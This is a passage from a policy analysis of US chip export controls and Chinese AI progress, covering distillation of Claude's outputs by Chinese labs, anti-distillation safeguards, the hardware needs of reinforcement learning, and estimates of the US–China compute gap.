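However, this text can't replace an RL run of the same size because, as Lambert pointed out, the model being trained in RL has to write the attempts itself. Claude's answers are useful mainly for fine-tuning, which needs far less text. DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples for R1. Lambert thought ten times Olmo 3's 20 billion tokens would be a reasonable amount, so the February volumes were already enough for a generous fine-tuning stage.

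Processing the same 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens itself, with a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, would have taken Alibaba about 1 to 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or only 3–9% of the compute used to pretrain V3. The share of GPU-hours would be higher. Alibaba benefited mainly from having a better model write the answers. Still, Lambert noted that paying for another company's model is one of the few ways a developer with more money than chips can get more compute.

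DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, in effect using it as a reward model for RL. This could help with tasks whose answers a program can't check. Lambert doubted that it mattered much, because there were few samples and grading by a language model is messy.

### How much of the progress it explains

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and none gave a measurement of distillation's contribution.

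Lambert's view is closer to the second. In February he wrote that distillation was not crucial to what Chinese laboratories achieved through post-training, and that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. The 150,000 figure now looks out of date as a measure of DeepSeek's querying, because Anthropic later counted about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks of July.

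In a mid-2026 post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argued more generally that a teacher's answers now contribute a smaller share of the final result. Before developers scaled up RL, fine-tuning accounted for much more of the improvement over the base model. Now developers follow it by generating and filtering more data and then running extensive RL. The strongest model is often not the best teacher either, which fits Hong and colleagues' finding that larger teachers barely improved their students.

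This argument is persuasive about the later stages of training, but a small share of the data can still be hard to replace. Lambert accepted that copied answers are probably very useful when a developer enters a new field, and gave the example of a physics benchmark on which American models were far ahead. Anthropic also reported that, in its own experiments, distillation produced significant gains with fewer exchanges than these companies had collected.

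Most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted in the documented campaigns took place between May and July 2026, too late to have helped R1 or DeepSeek-V3.2. Earlier querying may have been just as important, but there is less public evidence of it.

Other outside analysts also don't give a percentage. According to Just Security, researchers at Brookings suggested that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories get close to American performance with much less compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that companies with the most compute produced many of the most notable innovations, including reasoning models. That supports the idea that Chinese developers have benefited from following these companies, but followers can also learn from published research or simply from knowing that a method works.

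A shortage of data may explain why some companies distil more than others. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argued that independent laboratories distil because they lack the usage data that large technology groups get from their other businesses. However, Anthropic later attributed by far the largest distillation campaign to Alibaba, one of the biggest of those groups, which is evidence against this explanation.

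### Safeguards and the delay to GLM-5.5

Distillation is not illegal in itself, as Reuters noted, and American companies routinely distil their own models. OpenAI's terms of service restrict using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without permission. At a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026, US officials warned that collecting model output could in some cases amount to intellectual-property theft. Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no concrete commitments. The stolen payment cards and false identities that Anthropic described raise separate legal questions.

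The companies' main defences are to hide or summarise a model's raw reasoning, detect coordinated accounts, check customers' identities and share information with one another. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data collected by around 90 to 99%. The true reduction may be smaller, because a company can measure only the extraction it detects.

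Anthropic also tested how much hiding the reasoning matters. A student model trained on the full reasoning traces of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of them scored 71.8%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). The second student made 44% more errors, but its score shows that a developer can still train a capable model on summaries.

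Anthropic said its safeguards had cost it meaningful revenue because it turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. It also warned that distillers can move to less protected models, and reported that Z.ai did so after failing to copy Claude Fable's cybersecurity skills. Lambert thought distillation was almost impossible to prevent completely while companies sell access to their best models, and expected limits on chip sales to have far more effect.

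There is some evidence that the safeguards have slowed a Chinese developer. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026, but had not done so by the 26th. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that this was partly because safeguards against distillation had become more effective, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The person said Z.ai had hoped to finish by the end of the year, but that new American limits on overseas computing could delay the release until early 2027 or later.

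This account comes from one anonymous source, who described one model and only partly blamed the safeguards. GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters, and its size could have caused other difficulties. The safeguards evidently did not stop Z.ai from improving its models. In the same week, it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing 750-billion-parameter model and, according to the company, matches models three or four times its size.

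If distillation were the main reason the gap is narrow, a 90% cut in collected data should make Chinese models fall further behind over the next few releases. But the new American rule on overseas computing took effect on 19 November, only weeks after Anthropic announced its results, so if the gap widens in 2027, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

### What a follower can and cannot copy

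A follower can start quickly in a field where the leader's model is already good. The follower's model can learn from the leader's answers how to break up a long coding job, use tools and check its work, so RL begins with a model that sometimes succeeds. The follower can also have the leader's model write practice tasks, grade answers and help build training software. Followers can switch quickly to newer models too. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

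A company that buys a leading model's answers doesn't get its token probabilities, training methods or broad pretraining, and still needs chips for its own RL. Anthropic is only partly right that export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. Collecting another model's answers takes hardly any chips, and fine-tuning on them takes relatively few, so the controls mainly restrict what the developer can do afterwards.

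A model trained on another model's output can sometimes surpass it. Lambert gave the example of Claude Sonnet, which was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, partly because Anthropic had distilled it well from Opus. Qwen3-32B also passed its teacher after further RL. A Chinese developer with a good base model and enough compute for RL could do the same with the American model it had learned from. To improve further, it would then have to wait for a better teacher or find the next advance itself. The Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

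The leading developer also decides which of its models followers can copy and when. Anthropic said it had seen no attempts to distil Claude Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is available to the general public. An American company that uses its best model internally for months before selling access can gain a head start that distillation can't remove, though it gives up revenue in the meantime.

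## Which chips reinforcement learning needs

How fast a chip can pretrain a model depends largely on how fast it does arithmetic, but how fast it can generate rollouts depends more on how fast it reads its memory. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, is slow at arithmetic and fast at reading memory, so a developer loses much less by using it for RL than for pretraining. Huawei's Ascend chips now generate text for many of DeepSeek's users, and could in principle generate rollouts too. But generating rollouts and serving paying users require the same kind of chip, so a developer that can't serve its users is usually short of RL compute as well.

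### Why generating text is slow

A model with 32 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes. To generate one token of one rollout, an Nvidia H100 has to read all 64 gigabytes from memory, which takes 19 milliseconds at 3.35 terabytes per second. The arithmetic for the token, 64 billion operations, takes less than 0.07 milliseconds at the chip's top speed, so the arithmetic units sit idle more than 99% of the time.

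Generating many rollouts at once helps, because the chip can use each reading of the parameters for all of them. By these figures, an H100 would need about 300 simultaneous rollouts to keep its arithmetic units busy. But the chip also has to read each rollout's cache of earlier tokens, which takes up about 2.6 gigabytes for 10,000 tokens in a model like Qwen3-32B. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so with the parameters loaded it has room for only six such caches. Developers can fit more caches by spreading the model over several chips, but those chips still have to read every cache. *SortedRL* (2026) also identifies memory bandwidth as the main limit on generation speed.

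The chip's arithmetic speed, by contrast, limits how fast updates run. The rollouts are already complete, so the chip can process thousands of tokens together each time it reads the parameters, as in pretraining.

Using fewer bits per parameter also speeds up generation. *DeepSeek-V4* describes storing each parameter of the model's experts in four bits. Existing chips have the same peak arithmetic speed with these as with eight-bit parameters, so the immediate benefit is halving the data the chip has to read for them.

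### Measured shares of training time

Most measurements of the share of training time spent on generation come from synchronous training, in which the update waits until every rollout in the batch has finished. In *TAILROLL* (2026), generation took 1,946 of the 3,135 seconds in each step, or 62%, for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per rollout. *EfficientRollout* (2026) reports an average of 64% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports much higher shares of 91% for a maths model and 84% for a coding model with a 16,000-token limit, and over 95% with limits of 32,000 tokens or more. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) reports the lowest shares, 49% for an ordinary workload and 58% for one with longer reasoning.

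Longer rollouts raise the share, but they can't explain the difference between 62% and 91% at the same limit. The model, the software and the chips must affect it too, so no single percentage describes RL in general.

For much of the generation phase, the system is waiting for a few long rollouts to finish. In *EfficientRollout*'s Qwen run, half the rollouts finished within 13 seconds and 99% within 30, but the last took 88, so for about two-thirds of the phase at most 1% were still running. Memory speed matters most at this stage, because each read of the parameters serves very few rollouts. *APRIL* (2025) found a similar pattern in three datasets, where more than half the responses ended within a few thousand tokens and a few ran almost to the length limit.

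### Letting the generators fall behind

Asynchronous RL avoids most of this waiting by letting the chips that generate rollouts (the generators) use a model a few updates behind the one on the chips that update it (the trainers).

Khatri and colleagues compared PipelineRL, the continuous method used in ScaleRL, with a more common method, in which the generators write a large batch and the trainers split it across several updates, so the later updates use older text. PipelineRL approached a similar ceiling sooner, even though rollouts that are half-written when the parameters change keep their old caches. A maximum lag of eight updates worked best among those the team tried.

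This tolerance for lag means the generators don't need a very fast connection to the trainers. In pretraining, chips exchange large amounts of data at every step, whereas in RL the generators send back text, which takes up little space, and the trainers send out new parameters. R1-Zero's training steps took about 69 seconds each, so eight took about nine minutes. Sending 671 billion parameters of one byte each in that time requires a connection of about 10 gigabits per second. The links between H800s in the same server are more than 300 times as fast. In practice, the connection would need to be somewhat faster than 10 gigabits per second, because rollouts also become outdated while the model is writing them.

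The ScaleRL team studied lag rather than distance, so its experiments don't prove that RL works equally well over long distances. The American start-up Prime Intellect tested distance directly in 2025 with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model. Contributors in different places generated the rollouts on their own GPUs, and a central cluster updated the model. INTELLECT-2 started from Alibaba's QwQ-32B and improved on it only modestly, so the run showed that the method works but not that it can produce a leading model. Prime Intellect trained its 106-billion-parameter INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster of 512 H200s.

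Even when sites are far apart, each one still needs fast links between its chips. A model of DeepSeek-V3's size doesn't fit on one chip, so several chips have to work closely together to generate each token.

### The H20 as a test case

The table gives the commonly published specifications of four Nvidia chips.

| Chip | Arithmetic, 16-bit (trillion operations per second) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | Links within a server (gigabytes per second) |
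|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H800 | 989 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H20 | 148 | 4.0 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H20 has only 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed but reads memory 19% faster. Suppose that generation depends only on memory bandwidth and updates only on arithmetic. If generation takes a share *g* of the time on H100s, the same work on the same number of H20s takes

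*g* × (3.35 / 4.0) + (1 − *g*) × (989 / 148)

times as long. The next table applies this to the measured shares, treating them as if they all came from H100s.

| Work | Share of time spent generating | Time on H20s, compared with H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 0% | 6.7 times |
| RL, lowest measured share | 49% | 3.8 times |
| RL, *TAILROLL* | 62% | 3.1 times |
| RL, *History Rhymes*, maths | 91% | 1.4 times |
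| RL, *History Rhymes*, long rollouts | 95% | 1.1 times |

A developer with a few faster chips can do better by saving them for updates and using H20s only for generation. The standard ScaleRL setup used 64 GPUs for generation and 16 for updates. If these were H100s, about 54 H20s could replace the 64 used for generation, but replacing the 16 used for updates would take another 107.

These are best-case figures for the H20. Its slow arithmetic becomes the bottleneck at about 37 simultaneous rollouts, compared with about 300 for the H100, ignoring caches. Long rollouts in a standard model fill the memory before the batch gets very large, which favours the H20. DeepSeek's compressed caches leave room for more rollouts, so arithmetic speed matters more.

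Chinese companies bought H20s for more than serving users. In April 2025 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, argued that Tencent had already installed the chips in a facility used to train a large model, according to Fidelity's *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*.

### From the H20 to the H200

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion for that quarter and a $4.5 billion charge for chips and orders it no longer expected to use. The government reversed course that summer, but by November Nvidia had earned only about $50 million from H20s under the new licences, according to a summary of its accounts by Game Industry Library (2025).

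The H200 became eligible for case-by-case review in January 2026. It has 6.7 times the H20's arithmetic speed but only 1.2 times its memory bandwidth. Allowing the H200 therefore helps Chinese developers far more with pretraining and RL updates than with generating rollouts.

Nvidia reported for the quarter to July 2026 that it had American licences to sell small amounts of H200s to China, but that the Chinese government had restricted purchases. In the following quarter it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, although several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. American controls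 had limited supply for years, but by late 2026 part of the shortage was China's own choice, and that part doesn't count as compute denied by American controls.

### What the controls measure

American rules mostly measure chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 or H200 scores about 15,800 and an H20 about 2,400. TPP is a reasonable guide to a chip's value for pretraining, but it greatly understates the H20's value for RL.

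The November 2026 rule on data centres abroad has this weakness. According to Morrison Foerster, it applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, which equals about 760 H200s. If H20s counted in the same way, the threshold would equal about 5,100 of them, which together have 5.6 times the memory bandwidth of the 760 H200s. H20s may not count at all, because the rule covers only certain categories of chip and Nvidia designed the H20 to stay below the usual limits.

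Other rules do take memory into account. According to Nvidia, the April 2025 requirement covered the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. BIS's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, allows case-by-case review only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. It also caps each product's shipments to China at half the number sold for use in the United States. A chip made only for China, such as the H20, couldn't meet that condition.

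The controls therefore account for some of what RL needs. They fall short mainly in the rules that add up TPP across many chips. The controls on high-bandwidth memory, introduced in 2024, are probably better suited to RL because they restrict the component that determines how fast a model generates tokens.

### What Huawei's chips do for DeepSeek

DeepSeek announced on 1 December 2026 that Huawei's Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), DeepSeek also released the software it uses to run the model on these chips. Over two hours, requests averaged about 98,000 input tokens, the typical wait for the first token was 277 milliseconds, and each user then received about 138 tokens per second.

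These figures are good evidence that the chips can serve a commercial model, but they make the hardware look faster than it is. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reported that 97.2% of the input was already in the cache from earlier requests. Each chip therefore handled about 930,000 input tokens per second at full load but had to process only about 26,000 of them from scratch. Flash is also the smaller of DeepSeek's two models. Its V4 version uses 13 billion parameters per token, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro.

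DeepSeek's announcement was about serving users, not training. Generating a rollout is basically the same operation as answering a user, so the chips should be able to generate rollouts too. But in RL, the generators and trainers have to calculate nearly the same probability for each token, and in the early ScaleRL tests even two programs running on Nvidia chips differed enough to lower the performance ceiling. DeepSeek wrote software for V4 that produces identical results in training and inference, but matching a Huawei generator to an Nvidia trainer would probably be harder.

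There is less evidence that Huawei's chips can take over the updates or pretraining. According to ChinaTalk's article on *DeepSeek-V4*, DeepSeek still trained V4 on Nvidia chips despite working to move the training software to Ascend. Shan and Patel (2026) were more optimistic in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, describing Huawei's software as mature and expecting DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028 or even 2027. But they also reported that only a fraction of Huawei's processors and memory stacks meet the intended specification, so Huawei sells several weaker versions of the chip. Weaker memory would slow both rollouts and answers to users.

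### Rollouts compete with paying users

Even if RL can use chips that are too slow for pretraining, export controls may still restrict it, because the same chips are also the best ones for serving users. A company with 10,000 H20s can't use all of them for rollouts if its customers are waiting for answers.

At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, one Ascend chip serving users earns about 118 yuan (roughly $17) an hour, according to ifeng. At that rate, the 147,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek listed for R1 would have meant giving up about $2.5 million in revenue, more than eight times the rental cost it reported. The comparison is only illustrative because R1 was trained on different chips, but a successful service makes RL more expensive for a company that can't buy more chips.

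Demand from users varies during the day, so RL can use the chips that users don't need at quieter times. For V4, DeepSeek built a rollout service that other work can interrupt, which would suit chips that serve users at busy times and generate rollouts at night. Asynchronous training makes this easier because the trainers don't need every generator to be always available.

Serving users on Huawei chips can also help RL indirectly. Analysts cited by the Chinese financial site 中财网 in *昇腾+DeepSeek实现推理平权 国产AI算力商业化提速* (2026) argued that doing so frees Nvidia GPUs for developing new models. That is plausible even if Ascend chips never generate rollouts, but there must first be enough of them to meet users' demand. When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, it said a shortage of high-end compute was limiting its V4-Pro service and that prices would fall once Huawei shipped Ascend 950 systems in volume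 later that year. In November, DeepSeek was reportedly still capping free users to save compute.

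## Whether denied compute matters more or less than before

People who disagree about whether denied compute matters more or less than before are often measuring different kinds of damage. The move from pretraining to RL has probably reduced how much a chip shortage lowers a developer's test scores, but it has not clearly shortened the time the developer spends behind its rivals. Chips have also become more useful for giving long answers and running experiments.

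### Three ways to measure the damage

The first measure is capability lost, or how many points lower a developer scores on a given date because it has fewer chips. The second is delay, or how many months pass before it reaches the score its rival has today. The third is how much more compute it needs to make up a given handicap.

Suppose every developer's score follows

score = *a* + *b* × log₁₀ *C*,

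where *C* is compute and *b* is the slope. A developer with a tenth of the compute scores *b* points lower. The shortage costs it 15 points if the slope is 15, and 30 points if the slope is 30. These slopes are close to Ord's readings of the o1 charts for RL and for longer thinking. On this measure, a flatter slope makes denied compute matter less.

The compute needed to catch up falls as the slope rises. Making up a handicap of *h* points takes 10^(*h*/*b*) times as much compute, where *b* is the slope in points per tenfold increase in compute. If a developer is 15 points behind for a reason other than compute, such as poorer training problems, it needs ten times the compute with a slope of 15 but only 3.2 times with a slope of 30.

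If two developers are on the same curve and their compute grows *g*-fold a year, the one with 1/*k* of its rival's compute reaches the rival's current score after log *k* / log *g* years. This delay doesn't depend on the slope of the curve.

| | Slope of 15 | Slope of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost with a tenth of the compute | 15 | 30 |
| Compute needed to make up a 15-point handicap | 10 times | 3.2 times |
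| Delay with a tenth of the compute, growing fourfold a year | 20 months | 20 months |

Better algorithms shorten the delay because a developer can reach an old score with less compute. RAND estimated that algorithmic progress halves the compute needed every eight months. Combined with fourfold annual growth in chips, effective compute would grow about 11-fold a year, and the delay would fall to 11 months. As a rough check, Azhar and Petrovic estimated that China had an eighth of America's compute and was six to eight months behind. For that compute gap, the formula gives ten months, which is fairly close given that followers can also copy.

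### The case that it matters less

The argument that denied compute matters less than before is that scores rise more slowly with RL compute than with pretraining compute. As a rule of thumb, Ord's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* values a tenfold increase in inference at 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. If a tenfold increase in inference adds 30 points on AIME, the same increase in pretraining would add about 43, compared with about 16 for RL. A developer with a tenth of the compute would therefore have scored about 43 points lower when pretraining drove progress, but would score only about 16 points lower now. These estimates extrapolate a long way from results on one exam, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

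The best objection is that losing fewer points doesn't shorten the delay. On a flat curve, a developer with less compute is fewer points behind its rival, but each point also takes longer to gain, so the delay is the same. A few points can also make a large difference on long tasks, where errors add up.

If RL gains level off, two developers using the same recipe should end up near the same ceiling, and the one with more chips only gets there sooner. But the ceiling depends on the recipe, and the longer rollouts and larger batches that raised ScaleRL's ceiling helped only in long runs, which a developer with few chips might not have enough compute for. A rival with more chips can also move on to a stronger base model and harder problems.

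A developer that is behind can improve its model with less compute by copying the reasoning of a rival's better model, but only while the rival sells access to it. Copying therefore does more to keep a developer from falling far behind than to help it take the lead.

Algorithmic efficiency was the part of the argument that drew the most attention after R1. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*, from February 2025, described how DeepSeek's success encouraged people who thought efficient models had undermined a core assumption of the controls, that competing at the frontier requires huge numbers of the best chips. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* argues that Chinese businesses are "rapidly decoupling AI progress from sheer hardware volume". American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* also treats DeepSeek's models as a sign that developers can adapt, and adds that American officials lack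 good ways to track chips.

The main reply was Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025. As an illustration, Amodei wrote that a $1 million model might solve 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. Each tenfold increase in spending therefore adds 20 points, and a method that halves the compute needed adds 20 × log₁₀ 2, or about 6 points, at the same budget. Amodei argued that companies use such savings to train smarter models instead of buying fewer chips, because a smarter model is worth so much to them. If both sides adopt the method, both gain 6 points and the gap stays the same.

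Amodei also thought that DeepSeek-V3 was an ordinary step in a long trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model to a given level was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was worse than the best American models by about a factor of two in compute. So it would have been normal to train V3 for an eighth of what those models had cost a year earlier.

This reply is convincing if the concern is who leads. It is weaker if the concern is whether a Chinese model can do a particular dangerous thing, because the compute needed for any fixed capability falls over time, so a developer with few chips can eventually reach it. Denying compute then delays the capability, and the faster algorithms improve, the shorter the delay.

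The last part of the argument is that RL depends less on specialised hardware. Chips like the H20 lose much less of their usefulness in RL than in pretraining, and the sites that generate rollouts don't need very fast connections between them. Amodei noticed this early and wanted the United States to ban the H20 partly because it generates text well.

Looser chip requirements help only if a developer can get enough chips that meet them. *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, an online discussion of Huawei's large chip systems, describes them as plausible for RL if RL comes to use as much GPU time as pretraining, but it also says Huawei had imported all the memory and processor dies for the Ascend 910C chips inside them. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computation from each gigabyte. Huawei's disadvantage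 should therefore be smaller for generating rollouts, which depends mainly on memory, than for pretraining, though the memory gap would still be a serious shortage.

### The case that it matters more

RL compute adds to the compute a developer already needs for pretraining. In early 2025 this hardly mattered, because the RL stage used so little. Amodei called the period a "crossover point", when any company with a strong pretrained model could produce a good reasoning model, and predicted that it would end quickly as companies spent more on RL. A developer that uses as much compute for RL as for pretraining needs twice as many chips, and one that keeps scaling RL needs many more.

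The prediction has not clearly come true. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a Rhodium Group study from August (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), rated China and the "G7+" (the G7 countries and their partners) as level in AI models, but the G7+ as dominant in semiconductors. This is some evidence against the view that chips decide everything. However, Chinese developers were also renting American chips abroad and buying smuggled ones. Parity in August 2026 is therefore evidence of what they could do with the compute they actually had, and much weaker evidence of what they could have done if the controls had worked as intended.

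If a chip shortage makes a developer cut back on pretraining, its model may both start RL weaker and improve more slowly, because better-pretrained models seem to gain more from each increase in RL compute. A company can avoid this by building on someone else's open model, as Cursor did, but only if it doesn't need a better base model than that.

Longer reasoning gives the clearest argument for "more", because it raises the cost of every use. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* does not discuss export controls, but its arithmetic applies directly to a developer short of chips. Leaving out constant factors, Ord writes the total compute for a model as

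*C* ≈ *ND* + *C*post-training + *dNI*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of pretraining tokens, *d* the number of answers the model gives and *I* the tokens per answer. With 10¹³ pretraining tokens and 1,000 tokens per answer, serving users overtakes pretraining after 10 billion answers. With 10,000 tokens per answer, it does so after 1 billion.

Suppose serving already takes most of a company's compute. Ten times more pretraining compute roughly triples the total, because the larger model takes about three times as much compute to run. By Ord's 0.7 rule, getting the same improvement from longer thinking takes about 27 times as many tokens per answer, and so nearly 27 times the total compute. The 27-fold increase is an upper limit, since a company can save long answers for hard questions. The comparison still suggests that a company with many users needs far more chips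 to improve through longer thinking than through pretraining.

Suppose two companies have equal demand from users, and each needs 500 chips to give short answers. If answers become thirty times as long, each needs 15,000 chips. A company with 100,000 chips then uses 15% of them for its users and has the rest for research. A company with 10,000 can't serve all its users, even if it stops research.

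Moonshot AI ran into this problem in July 2026, when demand for its new 2.8-trillion-parameter model, Kimi K3, approached the company's capacity within days of release. Liu and Zhang (2026) report in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 suspends new subscriptions after 48-hour requested visit surge* that the company stopped taking new subscribers and promised all its available computing resources to existing ones. Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, linked the episode to China's wider difficulty in getting AI chips. Moonshot had already finished training a competitive model, so the shortage limited its business more visibly than it limited the model's ability.

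Nathan Lambert, quoted by the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), says that if chip export controls work, a large part of their effect is that much less AI can run in China.

The best objection is that serving costs fall quickly. Roodman and Bye measured a 13-fold annual fall, which would cancel a thirtyfold increase in the cost of an answer in about 16 months. A sudden rush of users can also overwhelm a company that has plenty of chips. Because K3 is an open model, companies elsewhere can run it on their own hardware, although Moonshot doesn't get the subscription income when they do. Even so, a company competing to offer the best current model faces the cost of long answers again with each new release.

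### Experiments and AI researchers

Developers also need chips to find out what works. Amodei pointed out that both DeepSeek and American companies have many more chips than they use to train their best-known models, and that they use the rest for research and failed training runs. He cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, a generation that includes the H100, H800 and H20. He guessed that this was a third to a half of what the main American companies had. If these figures are right, DeepSeek's early success is poor evidence that a developer can succeed with very few chips.

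David Feith, in remarks published by the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, argues more broadly that scale is a growing advantage in frontier AI, in training, experiments and deployment. That fits what is known about RL, where development took over 90% of the compute for Olmo 3. But a follower can skip some experiments by reading what others have published, and nobody has measured how many.

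AI systems that do research could make chips matter much more, because each copy of such a system needs chips to run. A developer with a tenth of the chips could run only a tenth as many copies of the same system. Suppose the leader's algorithms become four times as efficient each year and the follower's only three times, because the follower runs fewer experiments. If both keep their methods secret, the leader's advantage in effective compute grows by a third each year and is 2.4 times as large after three years. The simple delay formula assumes that both sides improve at the same rate, so it would understate the follower's delay.

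Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, puts recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI, at the centre of the policy dispute. On one side, Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls argue that the United States has limited time to use its lead in compute before AI can build its successors without human help. They also argue that the United States can risk slowing its own development for safety only if China slows down too.

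The other side, which includes Nvidia's Jensen Huang, expects self-improvement to be another ordinary step in AI development. It thinks tighter controls would speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, and that America would do better to keep China dependent on American technology. Rhodium Group doesn't fully agree with either side, and says each gives too little weight to the drawbacks of the policy it prefers.

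A good objection to the first camp is that published research narrows the gap. If the leader's AI researchers discover methods that leak or appear in papers within months, the follower gets most of the benefit without running the experiments. The objection is weaker if companies stop publishing, or if using the discoveries requires large numbers of chips. The evidence so far is mostly forecasts, which can't settle how large this effect will be.

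### How large the compute gap is

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI, is the most detailed comparison of individual sites. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They counted and measured the cooling units on its buildings, worked out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could use. They used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips would fill the buildings.

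Cottier and Bye estimate that about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910B chips are operating at Horinger, with the same computing power as 81,000 H100s. The 90% confidence interval is 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power, or over a million H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye searched for other large sites in China and found only two that probably match Horinger or slightly exceed it. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the campus will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, which would still be about an eighth of Colossus 2's present computing power.

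Comparing single sites exaggerates the national gap. Huawei had sold about 907,000 of its 910C chips by March 2026, equal to roughly 690,000 H100s, and only about a ninth of those chips were at Horinger. The restricted Nvidia chips that SemiAnalysis thinks have reached China are equal to about a million H100s, or thirteen times the compute at Horinger. Site size also matters less for generating rollouts or serving users than for pretraining.

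Nanos and colleagues base part of their smuggling estimate on trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. Some of this gap arises because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it sent them. The prices are better evidence of smuggling. Servers that passed through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. SemiAnalysis puts the suspicious trade visible in public statistics at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

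In January 2025, Amodei thought it possible to hide $1 billion of chip smuggling but hard to hide even $10 billion, and argued that well-enforced controls could stop China from getting millions of chips. SemiAnalysis's figures are higher than he expected smugglers could hide, which suggests that enforcement was much weaker than his argument required. The figures don't show that chips matter less. If anything, Chinese companies' willingness to pay smugglers' prices suggests that they think chips still matter.

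China mainly lacks chips, not buildings or electricity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) puts Chinese data-centre capacity at over 24 gigawatts, compared with 56 gigawatts in the United States. That US lead of 2.3 to one covers all data centres, including those with few AI chips. It is much smaller than the US lead in AI compute, which Rhodium Group puts at about six to one in 2027 without stricter enforcement.

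Rhodium modelled two policies. In the first, President Trump bargains with China and lets Chinese companies rent American compute through large American cloud providers. In the second, the government enforces strict limits on smuggling and rented compute and withdraws licences for the H200. The table converts the resulting gaps into lost points and months, using the formulas above and assuming that effective compute grows 11-fold a year.

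| Year and policy | US–China compute gap | Points lost, slope 15 | Points lost, slope 30 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, before stricter enforcement | 6 times | 12 | 23 | 9 months |
| 2027, strict enforcement | 12 times | 16 | 32 | 12 months |
| 2030, strict, weak Chinese chip production | 17 times | 18 | 37 | 14 months |
| 2030, strict, strong Chinese production | 5 times | 10 | 21 | 8 months |
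| 2030, bargaining, weak Chinese production | 5 times | 10 | 21 | 8 months |
| 2030, bargaining, strong Chinese production | 3 times | 7 | 14 | 5 months |

The last three columns are based on the assumption that leading developers on each side differ in compute as much as their countries do, which may be wrong for any one company. They also show the whole gap as a handicap, although only part of it is denied compute, because Chinese companies also have less money to spend and Beijing has itself held back H200 imports.

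Doubling the gap in 2027 sets China's developers back 4 to 9 points and a little over three months. That is a modest effect for such a large policy change, unless those months fall at a decisive time. A large increase in legal sales could help them about as much. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

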